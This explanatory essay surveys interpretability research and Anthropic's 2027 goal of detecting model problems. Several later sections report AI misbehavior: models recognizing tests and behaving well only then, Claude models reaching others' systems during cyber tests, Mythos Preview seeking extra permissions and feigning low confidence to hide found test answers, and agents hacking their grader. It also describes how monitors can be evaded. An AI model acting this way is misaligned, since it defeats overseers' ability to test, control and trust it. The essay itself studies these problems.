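- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's traits from text that seems unrelated to them

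The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behavior from the weights. This is an advantage for backdoors, since an auditor who doesn't know the trigger may never see the behavior or the activations behind it. However, the method needs a copy of the model from before the problem appeared, which developers have for their own models but outside auditors often won't.

The finetuned models reused functions their neurons already had from pretraining. Labels may therefore remain useful after finetuning, and a developer could check the neurons that changed most instead of labeling the whole model again. It is an open question whether this extends to the much longer reinforcement learning that frontier models go through.

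Shone and Dunlap also examined "unlearning", which trains a model to forget hazardous knowledge, in this case about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helped show how. Such a finding would matter to a developer deciding whether to release a model. Developers usually judge unlearning by whether the model's test scores fall, but the scores alone would not have revealed this.

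### Superposition between the neurons

Part of the disagreement is about where superposition occurs. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects it in the residual stream but not among the neurons. The residual stream has to compress much more. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 458,752 neurons write to the same 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream, which is 112 neurons per dimension.

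Linsefors also argues that superposition in both places would create too much noise. Two random directions in a residual stream of width $d$ overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. If $k$ unrelated features are active with strength 1, they add noise of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}$$

to a reading of any other feature. With $d$ = 4,096, that is 0.16 for 100 active features and 0.49 for 1,000. A neuron devoted to one feature can ignore moderate noise by firing only above a threshold. If the neurons were mixed as well, they would add noise of their own at every layer. A network could correct the errors, but Linsefors doubts that this would be worth the neurons it would take. Linsefors's remaining argument is empirical. VPD, a Goodfire method for splitting a model's weights into components, finds fewer active components in the feed-forward layers than there are neurons, so the components have no need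 to share.

None of this rules out superposition among neurons. A layer can check every pair among $m$ features with a number of neurons that grows only about as fast as $m^{2/3}$, even though the number of pairs grows as $m^2$. But training may not find such a solution in a real model.

Turner and colleagues at Anthropic hold the opposing view, that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on the context. They also identify a problem that would remain even if individual neurons were interpretable. To read a model like a program, researchers need to know how its parts affect one another. They can calculate a "virtual weight" between any two parts from what one writes to the residual stream and what the other reads. Because the stream has so few dimensions, many of these weights connect unrelated parts. Turner and colleagues call the irrelevant or harmful ones interference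 weights. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many virtual weights joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens.

Connections also multiply much faster than labels. If a model has $N$ neurons in $L$ layers of equal size, the number of pairs in different layers is

$$\frac{N^2}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{L}\right)$$

| Model | Neurons | Pairs in different layers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 458,752 | 102 billion |
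| Llama 3.1 405B | 6,709,248 | 22 trillion |

The larger model has about 15 times as many neurons and about 220 times as many pairs of neurons. Researchers may be able to ignore most of these pairs, but only if they can tell which connections the model uses. Turner and colleagues studied that problem in a single-layer model.

### From named neurons to predicted behavior

Several researchers doubt that readable neurons would change the outlook for interpretability much. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that people understand less than 0.01 percent of top models' inner workings and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Neel Nanda found the work interesting, but it did not significantly change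 his view of interpretability as a whole.

Hilton's 0.01 percent is a guess about how much of a model's computation people understand, while Cammarata's 90 percent is an estimate of how many of its parts have a single main role, so the two figures conflict less than they seem to. A person could know the job of every employee in a large company and still be unable to predict its next decision. But Hilton's figure is no easier to check than Cammarata's, because there is no agreed way to measure how much of a model someone understands.

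Cammarata concedes that some readers took the claims too far, and says that the news is not a full solution. Cammarata also thinks it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Potts's criticism has lost some force since November, because Tigges and colleagues and the two Anthropic posts supplied experiments that the essay lacked.

The choice of text remains a weakness. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that interpretability has to work in unfamiliar situations, because unexpected behavior appears there. Descriptions that predict neurons' activity well on ordinary documents may fail on other text. testingthewaters asks what text Goodfire used and suggests harder kinds, including jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts, tokens known to make models behave strangely, and random patterns that a model has to learn within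 the prompt. A neuron labeled "Colorado", for example, might help track a random pattern that has nothing to do with places.

testingthewaters also proposes a simple standard, which is that an explanation should help someone predict the model's behavior better than reading the prompt does. Goodfire's tests mostly ask whether descriptions predict neurons. Karvonen and colleagues came much closer to this standard with their test, in which none of three interpretability tools improved Claude's predictions, but they didn't include a tool based on neurons. As for whether 90 percent of poles really have one main job, inneratom-ai said in late November that their next study would test that estimate directly.

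## Anthropic's 2027 target and the dispute over whether the gap can close

In the April 2025 essay where he guessed that a small model might contain a billion concepts, Amodei also described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence" and gave Anthropic the goal that "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The date reflects his view that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He thought it basically unacceptable for people to be ignorant of how such systems work.

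Amodei's longer-term goal is a checkup that would have a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks exploit. Amodei compares it to a brain scan, and the 2027 goal is an intermediate step toward it. He would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035. He also says the race is not all-or-nothing, because each advance helps developers find some problems.

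### What would count as meeting the target

Amodei gives no test for the goal. "By 2027" could mean the start or end of the year, and you can't tell whether you have found "most" problems unless you know how many there are. The nearest substitute is testing on models in which researchers have planted problems. Anthropic had already tried this when Amodei wrote the essay. One team gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams looked for it. Several teams found it, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools.

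A fair test would need many such models, some without any flaw, and auditors who don't know what to look for. The interpretability tools would also have to affect the result. In Anthropic's later audit of Claude Haiku 3.5, agents that could search the pretraining data usually found the planted motive quickly, and the NLA added nothing.

Even meeting the goal might reassure developers less than it seems. Suppose a model has a serious problem with probability $p$, and a scan detects a share $d$ of such problems and never raises a false alarm. If the scan finds nothing, the remaining probability is

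$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d) + (1-p)}$$

With $p$ at 10 percent, this gives:

| Share of problems the scan detects | Chance of a serious problem after a clean scan |
|---|---|
| 15% | 8.6% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

Agents that had an NLA but no training data found Haiku's motive at most 15 percent of the time. This was one motive in one model, so it isn't a general detection rate, but at that rate a scan that found nothing would be only weak evidence that a model had no problems. A scan that found just over half of all problems would count as finding "most" of them, but would still leave about half the original risk. Real problems may also be harder to find than planted ones.

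### A terabyte and a paragraph

Hendrycks, a longtime critic of this kind of research, and Hiscott doubted that more time would help. Their essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) objects to trying to explain a model through its individual neurons and circuits. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can understand and use is perhaps a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. If a text that short could capture what the model does, they argue, developers could probably have built a much simpler model in the first place.

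They think such an explanation would leave out the unusual cases. Much of a model's complexity exists to handle situations where no simple rule gives the right answer, and many risks arise in those situations.

The size of Llama 3.1 405B supports the claim that no one person could hold a complete account of the model in mind. At two bytes per parameter, the model takes up 810 gigabytes. Labeling each of its 13.4 million positive and negative neuron activations in 12 words would take about 160 million words, or roughly one gigabyte. Reading those labels at 250 words a minute would take more than five years of full-time work, and the reader would still not know how the neurons work together.

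But an investigator usually has a particular question, and the answer can be short even when the model is huge. When Claude Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian, the useful explanation was that some training examples probably paired a translated prompt with an untranslated response. The explanation didn't need to be detailed enough to rebuild Opus. Hendrycks and Hiscott's own comparison with meteorology supports this, since forecasters can predict rain without following every molecule in the air.

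This reply works well for "Why did the model do that?", because researchers can examine the one event in question. It works much less well for "Would the model ever do that?", which covers every possible input, including the unusual ones that a short account leaves out. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs an answer to the second question. Amodei's goal is more demanding still, because it includes detecting problems that nobody has thought to ask about. The size argument is therefore a good reason to distrust a claim that a scan has ruled out problems, although it doesn't show that a scan can't find them.

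Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to problems with earlier interpretability research. A 2020 paper found that saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter to a classifier, barely changed when researchers randomized some of the network's layers. Heap and colleagues later found a similar problem with the scores of sparse-autoencoder features. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding a group of neurons involved in one task in Chinchilla, a 70B language model, but those neurons explained the model's behavior less well when the task's format changed slightly.

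The complaint about months of work is outdated. A trained researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand an attribution graph, and GPT-5 mini can annotate one for less than a dollar. The complaint that explanations are partial is stronger, since Anthropic's researchers got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The two critics still want researchers to look inside models, but they favor representation engineering, which looks for patterns across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty and strengthens or weakens them. They point out that models often behave much the same after researchers remove entire layers, and take this to suggest that the organization of the parts matters more than any single part. A detector built this way could count toward Amodei's goal, which doesn't require tracing circuits. So the AI Frontiers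 essay is a much stronger objection to full reverse engineering than to detecting problems from activations.

### Using models to explain models

Amodei proposes to handle the size of the task by having AI do most of it. Anthropic was already using language models to label features in 2025. It was also working on ways to find circuits automatically because it expected a model to contain millions of them. Advances in AI make the task larger, but they may also make the models that write the explanations more capable.

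Labeling fits this argument fairly well. Transluce's automated labels scored higher than an expert's, and labeling should take a smaller share of training compute as dense models grow. Some evidence also suggests that AI can do safety research with less supervision. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude trained other models to do better on public benchmarks for 10 categories of bad behavior, such as violating people's privacy. Claude worked on one category at a time, searching the literature and proposing methods and training data. It improved the target benchmarks in all 10 without making the models less capable.

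Claude could do this because each benchmark provided a score to improve. Anthropic acknowledges in the same report that measuring the success of alignment research, which tries to make models behave as intended, is much harder than counting known failures. Cotra (2026) adds in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether training has only taught models to game the alignment benchmarks.

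Interpretability has the same difficulty. Labels for a network with random weights can score about as well as labels for a trained one, and an NLA trained on false descriptions reconstructed activations almost as accurately as a normal one. An automated researcher told to improve either score could succeed without helping anyone understand the model. More compute would speed up interpretability research only as far as the scores measure understanding.

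### Who checks the explainer

People can't read 13.4 million labels, but they can check a random sample, and the sample doesn't have to grow with the model. Suppose they check $n$ labels and find no errors. The highest error rate $e$ that is still compatible with this result at 95 percent confidence satisfies

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05, \qquad e \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If all 3,000 labels in a random sample were correct, researchers could conclude that the error rate is below about 0.1 percent. The check would take 180 hours at 3.6 minutes per label, the time Transluce's expert took to write one, whether the model had a million neurons or a billion. A sample of current labels would certainly contain errors, but it would still give a good estimate of the error rate.

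A low error rate would be less useful if the errors fell on the units that matter most for safety. If an explainer mislabeled only 20 units, all involved in deception, a random sample of 3,000 labels would miss all 20 more than 99 percent of the time. Astral Codex Ten notes that the easiest way to train a model that interprets activations is to start from a copy of the model under study. An auditor who suspects that model of plotting would then be relying on a copy of it to interpret its activations. A different model could be used instead, but it may interpret the activations less accurately.

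Automated checks can also fail for more ordinary reasons. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used an AI agent to help search for such cases because there were so many transcripts. The search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed another set from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic noticed the omission in August while assembling transcripts for METR, and the missing set contained a fourth incident.

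Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person spending one minute on each would need about 77 working years. The new search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

The agent searched text, but an automated search of activations could fail in the same way. Checking the agent's judgments on the original 141,000 transcripts would not have revealed the omission, because the problem was which transcripts it had searched. People therefore need to check what an automated investigator leaves out as well as what it reports.

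### New models and the people to study them

Automation would help less if researchers had to start over with every release. They may not have to after finetuning. Shone and Dunlap found that finetuned models reused functions their neurons already had, and Torrielli and colleagues could read finetuned models with the original models' verbalizers. But in a newly pretrained model, a particular neuron may not have the same function as before, so researchers need new labels and have to train new dictionaries or NLAs.

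Labeling is probably the smallest obstacle, at about $309,000 for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Researchers also have to learn which tools they can trust on each new model and where to use them. For example, knowing which layer an NLA should read in Haiku doesn't tell them which layer it should read in Haiku's successor, and a fast release schedule may not leave enough time to find out.

The podcast host Robert Wiblin said in his introduction to a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda that interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. If that means from 5 to 300, the number of researchers grew about 2.3-fold a year. This is a little slower than the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimated for the computing capacity of AI chips, and half the 4.6-fold growth it estimated for the capacity to run AI agents. The figures of 5 and 300 are guesses, so the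 comparison is rough, but it suggests that hiring alone won't keep up with the number of tokens agents process.

Only some of these people work on finding problems in current models. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 full-time-equivalent researchers worked on interpretability aimed directly at concrete safety problems.

### Partial tools for particular tasks

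Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has stopped trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes the team's year-long shift from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems that matter directly for making advanced AI safe. Nanda had already told Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. The reason, according to a passage quoted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, is that models are too messy for researchers to understand enough of them to give the robust guarantees some people want.

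The team now judges its work by proxy tasks. A proxy task has a result that researchers can already measure, and success on it should make them more confident that they are making progress toward the real goal. The team starts with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model, reading its written reasoning or training a probe, and develops more complicated ones only if those fail.

This approach grew partly out of the team's experience with sparse autoencoders in 2024. The researchers had reduced reconstruction error for a given number of active features, but they didn't know what that meant for understanding a model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says that they learned far more from practical tasks, including the one in which a probe on sparse-autoencoder features generalized worse than an ordinary probe. They now think they would have progressed much faster if they had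 used such tasks from the start.

Their main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behavior (behavior that goes against what the developers intend) had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognizing tests and behaved well in them. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore found a direction $v$ in the activations associated with being tested and subtracted some of it while the model ran:

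$$h_{new} = h - \alpha v$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one token and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. When the direction was weakened, the model misbehaved in roughly 8 percent of cases. Nanda (2025) emphasizes in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that this simple technique worked better than more complex methods.

The result shows that partial understanding can be valuable, because the team made a broken test informative again without explaining how Sonnet recognizes tests. However, the model's true rate of misbehavior may be higher than 8 percent if the subtraction removed only some of its awareness of being tested, or lower if the subtraction disrupted other parts of the computation and caused some of the misbehavior itself.

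Some researchers think the pragmatic approach gives up too much. One commenter on Nanda's post argues that the most important scientific breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for how they will be useful, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to supply one in advance. Another replies that nearly all progress comes from modest improvements, so researchers who see a way to reduce risk through them should usually take it. The post argues that more researchers should do pragmatic work, given how many already pursue other aims, but it doesn't call for ambitious work to stop.

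*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects to using proxy tasks to measure progress and calls the approach "quietly broken". A method could indeed improve a chosen score without helping anyone understand the model. Someone who wants only a good harm detector can accept that risk, as long as the detector also works on new kinds of harm. The risk is more serious for Amodei's goal, because a proxy task tests whether a tool can handle a problem researchers have already identified, while a scan for "most model problems" would also have to find ones they haven't. Nanda's approach may reduce risk sooner, but it would make it hard to tell whether anyone had met the 2027 goal.

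### What developers can see inside models in late 2026

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about its models' abilities and tests, include examples of these tools in use. Astral Codex Ten discusses several from the card for Claude Mythos Preview. In one, Anthropic trained a linear probe to detect whether the model represented its situation as a test, and the probe found this 8 to 17 percent of the time, depending on the experiment. When researchers suppressed the representation, the model became modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but deception and power-seeking changed little.

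Interpretability gave Anthropic more reason to doubt the model's good test results. But Anthropic couldn't tell how much of the model's awareness of being tested it had suppressed, so the small effect on deception is only weak evidence that the model would behave as honestly outside a test. Anthropic addressed the problem more directly by writing tests that were harder for the model to recognize.

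In another case, Mythos Preview tried to break into parts of the computer it was running on to get more permissions. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for security risks and unsafe code. Switching those features off made the model more aggressive, apparently because they had been part of its reasons for holding back. The labels correctly described what the features were about, but they could mislead someone into switching the features off to make the model safer.

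An activation verbalizer was more directly useful when Mythos Preview accidentally found the answers to a test it was taking. The verbalizer's text indicated that the model planned to give the right answer with low confidence, because high confidence would look suspicious, and the model did answer that way. Amodei's scan should find this kind of hidden intention, but developers can't tell from one run how often they miss others like it.

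Using such findings in training is also risky. If training penalizes whatever a probe or verbalizer detects, the model may learn to represent the same thing in a way the tool misses. Amodei imagines developers working like doctors, who scan a patient, treat the disease and scan again, but in this case the second scan would look clean even though the problem was still there. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping some tools out of training, but they would have to use those tools sparingly, since repeatedly choosing between training runs based on their results could have a similar effect.

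Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) brings together its evidence on misalignment. The report bases its assessment on eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe misalignment affecting a model's behavior in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The eight do not include a claim that interpretability can rule out such problems. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes and that misalignment appears only in certain contexts. Reliable interpretability tools would help with both.

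Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a cybersecurity blogger. More capable models can do more damage with the same flaws, so the higher rating doesn't show that the company's tools had become worse.

In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had made them safe. They called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher level of risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out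 of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would conclude.

METR based its fairly brief review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so it did not examine the models' activations itself. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. Anthropic has since promised evaluators much more access.

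METR had reached a similar judgment earlier in the year. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which concerned Claude Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found several supporting arguments weak. It agreed partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Neither that record nor limited capabilities is evidence that anyone can see what a model intends. Both also become less reassuring as models improve, because a more capable model could do serious harm before anyone had weeks of experience with it.

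### Slowing the other side of the race

Anthropic doesn't appear to have publicly restated or withdrawn the 2027 goal during 2026. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still listed how well developers can look inside a model as one of three factors that determine whether they lose control of it, along with how carefully they train it and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

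Amodei's proposal for winning the race changed between 2025 and 2026. In the 2025 essay, he put much of his hope in faster interpretability research. He also suggested that export controls on chips could give democratic countries a one- or two-year lead over China, and that they could use part of it to make interpretability more reliable. By September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up.

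Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that a more capable group with similar aims could cause catastrophic damage.

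Amodei also explained why a delay would be more useful now than in 2023, when some people first called for one. Models then were too weak to deceive people or act independently in any serious way, so studying them would have taught researchers little about those dangers. Current models do these things, and he thinks even one or two extra years of studying them before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

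But a delay of that length would not be enough on Amodei's 2025 estimates. If powerful AI would otherwise arrive in 2026 or 2027, an extra year or two would move it to between 2027 and 2029. A reliable scan, which he estimated would take five to ten years, would arrive in 2030 at the earliest.
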